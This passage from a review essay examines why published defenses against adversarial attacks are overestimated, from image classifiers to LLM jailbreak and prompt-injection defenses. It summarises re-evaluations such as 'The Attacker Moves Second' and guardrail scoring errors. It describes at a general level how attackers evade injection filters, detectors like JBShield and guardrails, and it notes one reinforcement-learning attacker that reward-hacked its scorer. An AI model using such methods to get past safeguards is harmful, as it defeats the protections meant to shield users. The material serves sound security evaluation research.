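Ensemble everything everywhere is the hardest of the three to criticise from its published results. Its accuracy was high but believable, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size produced recognisable images of the target class, as expected. That test shows that the gradients are useful over large distances, but it is weak evidence about a search confined to 8/255, where the spikes in the loss matter much more. A longer attack would have revealed a problem, since Zhang and colleagues found that plain PGD with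 500 steps, not yet adapted to the defense, succeeded more often than AutoAttack.

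## Defenses for language models, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, much of the research on adversarial attacks had moved from image classifiers to large language models. A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party hides in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. Prompt injections are most dangerous when the model is an AI agent, meaning it can use tools to do things like send messages or delete files.

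Designers of language model defenses usually report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, so a weak test produces a figure that is too low.

### Why the image guidelines transfer poorly

The principles of the 2019 guidelines apply to text too, but many of the specific checks do not. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, to carry out and to evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. (Their first version had a milder title, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*.)

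Text is discrete, so an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness, and a gradient gives only a rough hint about which replacement might help. Automated jailbreaks also often maximise the probability that the model starts its answer by agreeing, but a model may agree and then write nothing harmful. This objective is therefore inconsistent, like several loss functions that Tramèr and colleagues found in 2020.

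Automated attacks outperformed people on images, but Rando and colleagues report that people still found more effective adversarial inputs for text than algorithms did. This undermines a warning sign from 2019, that a defense may be masking gradients if gradient-free attacks outperform gradient-based ones. With language models, gradient-free attacks often do better whether or not the defense masks gradients.

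Attacks on language models also have no natural perturbation budget. An altered photograph of a cat must still show a cat, but a harmful answer is harmful whatever the user typed. Threat models therefore let the attacker write anything, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. The easiest way to expose a bad evaluation of an image defense was to raise the budget to a point where every defense must fail, and testers cannot do this without a budget. It is also unclear which successes count. For example, getting a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied does not reveal a real weakness.

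Finally, someone has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Early studies searched the answer for stock phrases, and most now ask another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues list several problems with this:

- Many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless.
- An attack can fool the judge as well as the model.
- A defense that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses.

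The first problem makes a defense look worse than it is, and the third makes it look better. Testing an image defense with valid attacks could only overestimate its robustness. When a judge scores the attacks, however, the error can go either way, so the measured attack success rate is no longer a reliable lower bound on the true rate.

Prompt injections are easier to score because a program can often check whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction. AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office tasks, scores them this way.

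Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than securing a classifier, since some content is never acceptable. They answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Another opposing view is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but see little improvement in the worst case. Their new title overstates their argument, which mostly shows that progress is hard to measure. They recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, formally defined problems, like those the ℓ∞ budget once provided.

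### Twelve defenses re-tested in 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and eleven colleagues attacked twelve published defenses and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They presented the work in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

Nasr and colleagues found two common faults in how researchers test defenses for language models. Some researchers reuse a fixed list of malicious prompts that worked on earlier models. Others run a general-purpose automated attack with little computation and without adapting it to the defense. They usually choose GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to suggest replacement words. A standard run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise about 20 words or word fragments, so designers have a reason to cut it short. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive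 testing to be in a worse state than it was for image defenses a decade earlier.

They used four kinds of attacker, none of them new in principle:

- a gradient-based attack, GCG, which they ran against only one defense
- a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inputs that came closer to success
- a search in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising inputs, for up to 800 queries
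- more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes

They chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defense. The table covers the seven defenses they added to ordinary models on AgentDojo. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro except in the GPT-5 Mini column. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template, so these are new measurements, not the designers' published figures.

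| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Search | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | uses markers to set trusted text apart | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | detects injections with a small classifier | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
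| PromptGuard | same | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | same | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | detects injections with a proprietary filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a published attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimised instruction to the prompt. It succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which retrains a model to disrupt harmful internal states, and in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to separate instructions from data.

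Data Sentinel checks whether an input stops a model from repeating a secret key. Its designers tested it with GCG and with hand-designed adaptive attacks, and reported that it detected almost all of them. A reinforcement-learning attack later evaded it every time, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

Knowledge of a defense can help an attacker. In the experiment on MELON with a Llama model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time when Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker the MELON paper and its implementation.

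The headline overstates the contrast between old and new figures. Nasr and colleagues write that fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, but the 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model that other researchers had already hardened. On Gemini, Spotlighting reduced the fixed attack's success only from 30% to 28%, so even a test with fixed attacks would have shown that it did very little.

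The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense added to that model, including a useless one, would have appeared to stop it every time.

Some of the defenses may offer partial protection. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search's success from 75% to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues say the prompting defenses offered no improvement. The comparison uses 80 cases and a search whose results vary a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, but did not test this. PIGuard also partly resisted the attacks, but with it the agent finished only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defense.

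Nasr and colleagues selected defenses to cover a range of techniques rather than at random. They left out defenses such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Injected text cannot change that plan, so the attack would have failed in most of the study's scenarios. Nasr and colleagues point out that these defenses suit only some tasks and make agents less useful. The study shows that many published figures were badly wrong, but it does not show that every kind of defense fails.

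### Comparing people with automated attacks

Nasr and colleagues compared human attackers with the search attack on 29 combinations of model, defense and task. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries. People as a group also needed fewer queries.

That comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario independently, while the search was run only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The participants also spent different amounts of effort on different scenarios. A fair reading is that a large group of motivated people beat one run of this program, and that a single skilled person did about as well as the program.

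Success rates per submission would have been misleading. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defense and 23.8% with PromptGuard, but PromptGuard probably did not make the model so much more vulnerable. Beginners and people who resubmit the same text lower the average, and their share of submissions can differ between challenges. Two entries for GPT-5 behind Protect AI's detector show a 0.0% success rate, although the competitors supposedly beat every challenge. Those rates may have been slightly above zero before rounding.

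Automated scoring also made errors. AgentDojo's scoring program sometimes misjudged a submission, so human judges decided appeals. In the test of StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score by exploiting language models' tendency to repeat text. This was reward hacking, and the higher score was not evidence about the defense. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand to make sure none relied on a scoring error.

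Nasr and colleagues make recommendations similar to the 2019 guidelines, with more emphasis on testing by people. They say designers should spend time trying to break their own defense by hand, release the code, and make the system easy for others to interact with. They say companies should keep employing human attackers and tell them which defenses are in place. They also warn designers not to treat the new automated attacks as a target to beat, since withstanding them is necessary but not sufficient. None of the designers of the twelve defenses seems to have published a reply.

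### Other re-evaluations

Other teams have broken some of the same defenses. Jia and colleagues attacked StruQ and a related defense, SecAlign, with an adapted version of GCG. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for two benchmarks. On one, the attack succeeded about 100% of the time against StruQ and 88% of the time against SecAlign. On the other, it succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against StruQ and 46% of the time against SecAlign. The rates originally reported for both defenses were near zero. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight defenses for agents in 2025, each more than half of the time.

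A re-evaluation of JBShield is more informative about the original mistake, because JBShield's designers had run an adaptive test. JBShield checks for two signals inside a model, one for harmful content and one for jailbreaking, and flags a prompt only if both exceed a threshold. The designers modified GCG to weaken the first signal and strengthen the second, and the attack never succeeded. An attacker needs to suppress only one signal, so strengthening the other seems to have been unnecessary at best.

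In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) kept the harmful-content signal low, left the detector's other signal alone, and added a term that made the model less likely to refuse. Their attack's success rate averaged 46.2% across five configurations of the detector and was 53.4% in the strongest. Against the full defense, which also tries to correct the model's answer, the rate was 30.7%. They needed three versions of the attack to reach it. They tested only GCG-style attacks, so other attacks might do better, and the main figures come from one Llama model.

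Derya and Sunar also describe an earlier break of Circuit Breakers by Schwinn and Geisler, who made three changes to an attack from the original evaluation and reached a 100% success rate. That attack alters the model's internal representation of the words, so the attacker must run the model directly. Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% with ordinary text, so the failure does not depend on that access.

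How secure a defense appears also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which an automated attacker tried to make a model disclose protected information. The strongest defenses that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed. They would have appeared secure in a test that stopped after 200 rounds. A filter on the model's output prevented any leaks in 15,000 attacks, but the attackers could not see inside the system.

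Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which Narisetty and colleagues quote, show the same effect more gradually. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one in a hundred would succeed more than 99% of the time. The measured rate was lower, so some tasks were evidently much harder to attack than others, but the single-attempt figure still greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

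### Refusals credited to a guardrail

The errors so far all made the attacker too weak. An evaluation can also go wrong by giving the defense information it would not have in real use. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found this error in tests of guardrails, which are separate classifiers that check a request before the model answers it.

A system with a guardrail can refuse a request in two ways. The guardrail may block it, or the guardrail may let it through and the model may refuse. Published results usually add the two together and credit the total to the guardrail. Separating them is easy, because a block replaces the model's answer with a fixed message that a program can count. The guardrail's share is

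blocks by the guardrail / (blocks by the guardrail + refusals by the model)

Zhang and colleagues measured this share for one text-only guardrail in front of two models, using 100 harmful requests in each condition. In two of the three settings, the attacker had encoded the requests to disguise them.

| What the guardrail could read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share |
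|---|---|---|---|
| only a harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all other refusals | 0% |
| the encoded request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| the plain request behind the encoding | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The last setting cannot occur in practice, because if a guardrail could read the plain request, the encoding would already have failed. Yet the guardrail looked excellent in this test, where attack success fell from 25–48% to 1%. A stronger attack would not have fixed the test, because the guardrail was not reading the attack.

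Even a careful evaluator can make this error by reusing published code. Zhang and colleagues traced it to a published program that stores each prompt in a single field, so it cannot distinguish what the attacker sent from the original request in the benchmark. They found the same gap in four other test programs and in the benchmark itself.

Its effect depends on where the defense uses the text. The effect was large for the guardrail and absent for a defense that takes a majority vote over several reworded requests. For ECSO, which re-checks answers to requests that include images, the largest benefit in the study shrank from 63 percentage points to three, and the remaining three points were not statistically significant.

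The image setting could occur in practice, and there the total number of refusals hides the guardrail's failure. On one model, a system with a text-only guardrail refused 91 of 100 harmful requests in images, while a system with a guardrail that can read images refused all 100. The text-only guardrail blocked none of the 91, while the image-reading guardrail blocked 99 of the 100. Text-only guardrails also let through every harmless image request, so they failed because they never received the images, not because they misjudged them.

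Zhang and colleagues devised the main analysis after collecting the data, which would normally be a reason for caution, but they then registered predictions and confirmed them on 20 new combinations. They note that the share describes which component refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented. A model with a useless guardrail may still be safe. Comparing attack success with and without the guardrail would show how much harm it prevented, provided that the guardrail reads only what the attacker sends.

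Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) catalogued 63 jailbreak defenses in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*. They likewise want designers to report the improvement over the undefended model, and they add that a safe final answer can hide unsafe earlier steps, such as an agent's use of a tool.

### Testing since October 2025

Judging by a handful of papers from 2026, designers have tested their defenses against adaptive attacks more often since *The Attacker Moves Second* was published. These papers are not a representative sample, and the attackers in their tests differ greatly in strength. The figures in this table come from the designers' own tests.

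| Defense | Attacker | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SecOPD | a language model trained against this defense | 9.0% |
| RETA | six automated attacks, averaged | 2.9% and 3.8% on two models |
| PIPETTE | automated attackers with about 250 tries | up to 10% |
| SkillSonar | the original attacker with three rounds of refinement | up to 43.3%, depending on the type of risk |
| Derya and Sunar's detector | a white-box attack on the detector | up to 7% |

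*SecOPD* (2026) has one of the more convincing evaluations. A trained attacker succeeded 97.9% of the time against an undefended model, which shows that the attack works, and 9.0% of the time against SecOPD. The paper also gives results for MetaSecAlign under three attacks. A fixed attack succeeded 28.9% of the time, a basic adaptive attack 5.5%, and an attacker trained against the model 94.0%. A designer who stopped at the second attack could have claimed an adaptive evaluation and a success rate of 5.5%.

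RETA's lower figures are weaker evidence. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that the same six attacks had average success rates of 12.5% and 5.0% against MetaSecAlign. Two other teams broke MetaSecAlign about 95% of the time, though on different models and tasks. The six attacks averaged only about 32% and 14% even against undefended models, and attacks that usually fail without a defense cannot show much about a defense.

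Averaging also violates the 2019 rule that an input counts as broken if any attack breaks it. On the first model, the best single attack succeeded 7.5% of the time and the average was 2.92%. An attacker who could use all six attacks would therefore succeed between 7.5% and 17.5% of the time, where the upper bound is the sum of the six success rates.

SkillSonar is a set of protective instructions for agents, and its main results use attacks that its designers created before they finished it. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) reports the adaptive test in an appendix. That test used three rounds of refinement, far fewer than the 247 that the strongest defenses survived in the 500-round campaigns. Even so, attacks on the hardest type of risk succeeded 43.3% of the time, compared with 53.3% without the defense.

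PIPETTE's tests were small as well, with 40 tasks chosen because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (2026) also describes an experiment in which the researchers trained one copy of a model on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another on 4,282 from a second tool. In the worst case, new attacks broke the first copy on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated the same few techniques. If so, the number of successful attacks in an evaluation is also a poor measure of how much the evaluation covered.

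Adaptive testing is less common for defenses that enforce rules outside the model, for example by checking every tool call against a list of permissions. Narisetty and colleagues found that researchers still test these defenses mainly with fixed attacks, though Progent's designers had run some adaptive tests on theirs. When Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent, it cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and their adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

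The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, which is a warning sign here as it was in the evaluation of ME-Net. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten template and a small model, and they describe the result as consistent with robustness but not proof of it. Rules outside the model may well be harder to defeat than a classifier, because persuading the model is no longer enough, but this test was too weak to show whether they are.

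Some newer evaluations are also more open about their limits. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) re-tests several jailbreak defenses with an attacker who knows each one, and identifies the one defense for which an adaptive attack would have required too many resources. *PIArena* (2026) provides a common platform for testing defenses against prompt injection. In its experiments, defenses that do well on one benchmark often fail on others, and an adaptive attack works better than fixed ones against nearly all the defenses.

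Strong attacks remain hard to obtain, however. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues say in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) that most researchers withhold their adaptive attackers for fear of misuse. They found only one that others could reproduce, and it rarely worked even on older models. Human testing is also becoming less informative. Attacks reused from a public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

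Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a group of cooperating AI agents to get past every model they tested, including four versions of Gemini. They had switched off Gemini's external protections, so the result applies to the models and not the finished products. They gave the attacker harmless goals, such as an irrelevant tool call, so a model got no credit for recognising an obviously malicious action after the injection had already worked. A program checked the results. More capable attacking agents succeeded more often against every model, so a low attack success rate may be due as much to a weak attacker as to a strong defense.

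## Why the errors persist

Researchers overestimated defenses in 2016 and were still doing so in 2026, for images, speech and text. There are several explanations, but each fits only some of the cases. How much there is to explain depends on how common the errors are, which is harder to establish than it looks from the long list of broken defenses.

### How common the errors are

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they examined, but this doesn't measure how often defenses fail across the field, because re-evaluators choose their targets. Uesato's team picked defenses whose evaluations they already doubted, and Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because its evaluation looked wrong. A researcher whose attack fails also has little to publish, so the literature probably omits many failed attacks.

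Choosing defenses for variety also biases the sample. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI systems can break published defenses, leaves out near-duplicates, such as the dozens of variants of adversarial training whose differences affect how a model is trained but not how to attack it. Tramèr and colleagues likewise took one defense per idea. Adversarial training has held up better than any other method, so these samples contain too few of the defenses most likely to withstand attack.

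Two samples better indicate how common the errors are. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses from ICLR 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. Their sample included almost every defense at that conference, but it covered only one conference, a year before the guidelines. AutoAttack's first trial lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 out of 49 non-random models, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. This suggests that small overestimates are nearly universal and large ones affect about a quarter of models. The true share of large errors is probably higher, since AutoAttack misses some of them.

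Neither sample is strong evidence about the rest of the literature. *AutoAdvExBench* identified 1,652 papers that appeared to propose defenses, but the large re-evaluations of image defenses together cover fewer than 100.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of these papers follow the 2019 guidelines. The closest work is a survey of backdoor defenses, *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which covers 183 papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading conferences. About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defense (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences), and about 80% released code.

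The 58% figure is hard to reconcile with the claim in the survey's introduction that researchers "almost never" test against attackers who know about the defense. The figure also doesn't measure how good the adaptive attacks were, so most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke would have counted as compliant.

Other surveys cover different mistakes. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) had two reviewers check each of 30 papers from the top four security conferences against a list of pitfalls, such as unrepresentative data, and found at least three in every paper. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) applies a similar method to security research involving language models, and reports that researchers discussed only 15.71% of the pitfalls likely present in their own papers. These figures don't measure how often robustness claims fail, but they suggest that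 faulty evaluation is common in neighbouring fields and that researchers rarely acknowledge it in their own work.

For prompt injection, there are only impressions of how common faulty evaluations are. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that many academic evaluations rely on non-adaptive attacks, but gives no number.

### A claim that no attack works

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, published when the study of thirteen defenses came out, Carlini (2020) suggested three causes for the failures: evaluating a defense properly is difficult, qualified reviewers are scarce, and designers have no incentive to be thorough. He had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved, but ended up unsure whether they had.

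By his count, ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, so ignorance of such attacks would be a poor explanation for the errors. He does not include it in his list.

Robustness is hard to evaluate because the designer has to show that no attack works, and an attack may fail only because it was a poor one. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason. Careful designers and even professional attackers make mistakes, as we would expect if this difficulty were the main cause.

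The detector in "Turning a weakness into a strength" is a good example. It rejects an image if random noise changes the model's answer too much, or if an attack on the image needs too many steps to change that answer. The attacker therefore needs an image that the model misclassifies confidently, but not too confidently. Tramèr and colleagues looked for one by blending the original image x with a confidently misclassified version x′:

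α · x′ + (1 − α) · x

A search over 1,000 evenly spaced values of α between 0 and 1 sometimes failed because the only values that worked were below 0.0001. A binary search, which moves α up or down depending on which of the two checks the image fails, found them. A designer who had the same idea but stopped after the first search would have overestimated the detector's robustness.

Re-evaluators can also get their measurements wrong. The first published attack on the defense Ensemble everything everywhere exceeded its budget, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks need rigorous testing too. After breaking asymmetrical adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues thought their own figures were close to the truth, partly because more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. They acknowledged that, without a proof, they were judging from experiments.

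However, difficulty does not explain the impossible figures in the papers on AI-Guardian, Sabre and error-correcting codes. Readers could see those in the plots without having to invent an attack.

### Guidelines that require judgment

"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness", which set out the 2019 guidelines, warned that a defense could satisfy every item on its checklist and still be worthless. If the guidelines fail because they require judgment, we would expect to find researchers who took the recommended steps and still got the wrong answer. Roth and colleagues correctly averaged their attack over the detector's random noise but gave it the wrong objective. Verma and Swami plotted their error-correcting codes defense's accuracy against the perturbation budget but misread the plot.

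Reviewers have the same trouble. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a defense paper that ICLR rejected in 2020. A reviewer had told the designers to follow the community's guidelines and run an adaptive evaluation. They had already run one, so they asked how to design a more effective attack, and got no reply. The reviewer may well have been right that the attack was weak, but the advice to follow the guidelines was useless to designers who thought they already had.

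Some of the checks need hardly any judgment, though. No defense can do better than guessing if the attacker is allowed to turn every image grey. On MNIST, the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image of a different digit is less than 9, so a paper that reports a larger median distance to an adversarial example must be wrong. A reviewer could apply either rule in a minute, so the need for judgment doesn't excuse the errors in Sabre's evaluation.

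The guidelines also don't cover some errors. Zhang and colleagues, studying guardrails, point out that Kerckhoffs' principle limits what an evaluation may hide from the attacker, but not what it may give to the defense. With the same attack, prompts, defense and scoring, they found a statistically significant benefit in either three of four settings or none, depending only on which text the defense was given. A designer with excellent judgment about attacks could still overlook the effect of that choice.

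### What designers gain from a thorough test

Carlini argues that someone who has spent six months building a defense has no reason to try seriously to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that nobody will publish. He doesn't think researchers set out to do bad evaluations. They have limited time, and nobody requires them to spend it on an attack that gains them nothing even if the defense survives.

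I think this matters most when combined with the difficulty of the task, because designers publish only the defenses that pass their tests.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers try 105 ideas, of which five work, and publish every one that passes their tests. If the tests wrongly pass 20% of the ineffective ideas, researchers publish 20 bad defenses along with the five good ones, so 80% of published defenses are bad. If better testing cuts that error rate to 5%, they publish only five bad defenses, but half of the published defenses are still bad. Evaluation can therefore improve a great deal while researchers who re-test published defenses still break many of them. This argument assumes that few ideas work, which seems likely but is hard to check because researchers don't publish the ideas they abandon.

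Incentives probably also push errors towards the result the tester hopes for. The bug in the first attack on Ensemble everything everywhere exaggerated the attackers' success. Lee and Kim corrected the figures for DiffPure, then tested their own purifier with a drastically simplified stand-in. People debug a disappointing result more thoroughly than a welcome one, so these errors don't imply dishonesty.

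In the "Turning a weakness into a strength" paper, PGD succeeded nearly four times as often with one loss as with another. The defense's designers had both numbers but less reason to be unhappy with them than Tramèr and colleagues did. Tramèr and colleagues knew that the two losses usually give results within a few points of each other, so they read the code and found that a sign function was missing.

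However, self-interest does not always lead to weak evaluations. The paper that introduced cascade adversarial training reported 16% accuracy for its own defense under a strong attack, and ICLR accepted it.

As far as Carlini can tell, conferences accept a defense only if it claims to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and they reject good papers with narrower claims. Eykholt and colleagues disagree with much of the attack literature, which they think assumes unrealistically powerful attackers, but they too believe that a defense has to look almost perfect to get published. Neither measured acceptance rates. If they are right, researchers who honestly report modest results have to compete for publication with others who report inflated ones.

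*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards attacks more than defenses and holds defenses to a stricter standard. Among the papers cited in 16 surveys, Zhang counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. At security conferences the ratio was 2.10 to 1. This complicates the incentive explanation, because a field that favors attacks should catch bad defenses quickly.

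But an attack paper in this count is any paper that mainly demonstrates or improves a way to exploit a model, and few of those need to involve a published defense. The ratio also depends on which surveys he used. A survey on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defense papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defense papers. His sample also has slightly more defense papers than attack papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the conferences that accepted all thirteen of the defenses broken in 2020.

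### Too few expert reviewers

Carlini estimated that each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS received between 50 and 100 defense papers. With that many, he argued, a few will reach only reviewers who have no experience evaluating defenses, and some of those will be accepted by luck. For example, if each of 75 submissions has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of getting no experienced reviewer, about four will get none, and the chance that every submission gets one is only 2%.

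A shortage of experts should make reviewing erratic, with bad papers accepted and perhaps good ones rejected. ICLR 2020 fits this well. Eykholt and colleagues quote a reviewer who helped to sink one defense by calling it "merely a clever version of gradient masking". The same conference accepted k-Winners-Take-All, whose designers masked gradients on purpose. (Eykholt and colleagues take no position on whether the rejected defense worked.)

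Security conferences accept far fewer papers on defenses than on attacks. Eykholt and colleagues counted four papers on defenses against adversarial examples at IEEE S&P and USENIX Security in 2023, and 21 on attacks. But strict reviewers evidently still miss flawed evaluations sometimes. S&P accepted AI-Guardian that year, even though a plot in the paper should have led reviewers to reject it.

Even an expert can't find every flaw by reading the paper. Reviewers rarely have time to run a defense, and a missing sign function or a rounding error in a software library appears only in the code. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in The Odds are Odd, so better reviewing probably wouldn't have caught its flaws, though it would have caught Sabre's.

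### Computing time and code that doesn't run

If computing time were the main problem, the worst errors would be in the slowest defenses. One thorough attack on a diffusion purifier can take weeks of computing. The detector in "Turning a weakness into a strength" is also slow because it runs an attack on every image it checks. Trying 1,000 blends of a single image took several minutes. The slower version of ME-Net needs about a second of processor time just to reconstruct each image, so Tramèr and colleagues limited their tests of it.

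Many errors were easy to avoid, though. A larger step size, which requires no extra computation, would have exposed much of the ensemble diversity defense's weakness, and a one-line edit was enough to break Sabre.

Public code matters more to later researchers than to a defense's designers, who already have it. *AutoAdvExBench* started from 211 papers with public code and ended with working versions of 46, so most defenses are hard for an outsider to test. But the thirteen teams whose defenses were re-evaluated in 2020 had all shared their code, and their figures were still wrong. Releasing code mostly helps other researchers find such mistakes sooner.

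### Breaks that later researchers miss

Conference papers usually aren't updated after someone breaks the defenses in them, so later designers and reviewers who don't hear about the break will keep using the old figures and repeating the old ideas. The 2019 guidelines mention many defenses built on work that others had already broken, and an "unfortunately large number" that fell to existing attacks without modification. Sabre's designers compared it with ME-Net four years after the attack on ME-Net.

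Research on backdoors shows a similar lag. According to Abad and colleagues, the five defenses researchers most often use for comparison and the five attacks they most often test against all date from 2021 or earlier.

Still, the information was usually available. The guidelines pointed readers to RobustML, a website that tracked which defenses had been broken, and the 2020 study that broke ME-Net is one of the best-known papers in the field. Sabre's reviewers could have found the break, but they weren't required to look for it.

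Some designers knew how earlier defenses had failed, and their own failed anyway. The noise check in "Turning a weakness into a strength" is related to a defense that other researchers proposed in 2017 and that an attack broke in 2018. The new detector had a second check that would have stopped that attack, but it did not stop the next one. Carlini noticed something similar in other papers, whose designers knew about the most famous mistake in the field, which is just making the attacker's search harder. They made that mistake even though they argued at length that they had avoided it.

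### Signs of improvement

Evaluations did improve. Carlini recalls that earlier designers often showed only that existing attacks failed, whereas most designers in his 2020 sample had tried to break their own defenses. AutoAttack has since made many simple mistakes easy to catch in evaluations of ordinary classifiers.

Carlini complained in 2020 that defenses were still failing "in just the same way as before", by making gradient descent difficult. That is a little unfair to the designers. The Odds are Odd and asymmetrical adversarial training failed because of badly chosen objectives, which he and his co-authors had called a deeper problem. Choosing a bad objective is a subtler error than testing a randomised defense with a single random draw.

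The improvement did not carry over to language models. Even xAI and Meta's Llama team have run evaluations with the fixed lists of old malicious prompts that Nasr and colleagues criticise. Defense designers in a new area seem to start with fixed attacks and learn about adaptive ones later, even when the older literature is easy to find.

### The same errors in privacy research

Privacy defenses provide a check on these explanations because they involve a different kind of attack. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in a model's training data. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-tested five defenses against this attack and found that the original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by about a factor of ten. Some designers had used outdated attacks or had not adapted them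 to the defense. They had also compared their defenses with poorly tuned versions of DP-SGD. This training method, which limits and blurs each record's influence, beat all five defenses when it was tuned well.

Another fault was averaging over the whole dataset. Aerni and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately absurd "defense" that publishes whether one particular person's record was in the training data and reveals nothing else. For a dataset D, any attack on it satisfies

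true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 1/|D|

With 50,000 records, the attacker appears to gain at most 0.002 percentage points over guessing, although one person has lost all privacy.

In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) studied attacks that reconstruct recognisable faces from a model trained on them. They kept the standard attack but replaced its loss and raised its learning rate tenfold. On one dataset, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, depending on the model. The largest increase was for a defense called NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%.

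The scoring was also unreliable. For one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, but an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them.

These evaluations don't use perturbation budgets or the 2019 checklist, so neither can be the cause of the errors here. In each field, the people who claim that attacks fail also test that claim themselves, usually with an attack that others designed for something else. The two studies are not wholly independent evidence, because Tramèr worked on the first and the second takes its argument partly from his earlier work.

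Smith and colleagues found the largest increases in leakage among the defenses that had reported the strongest privacy. This is partly because leakage from the undefended model was already 82.3% and could not double. But leakage from NegLS also rose more in absolute terms, by 59 percentage points compared with 15 for the undefended model. One would expect this pattern if designers publish whatever passes their tests, because the most impressive results would then include those where the tests missed the most leakage.

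## Proposed reforms of evaluation and publication

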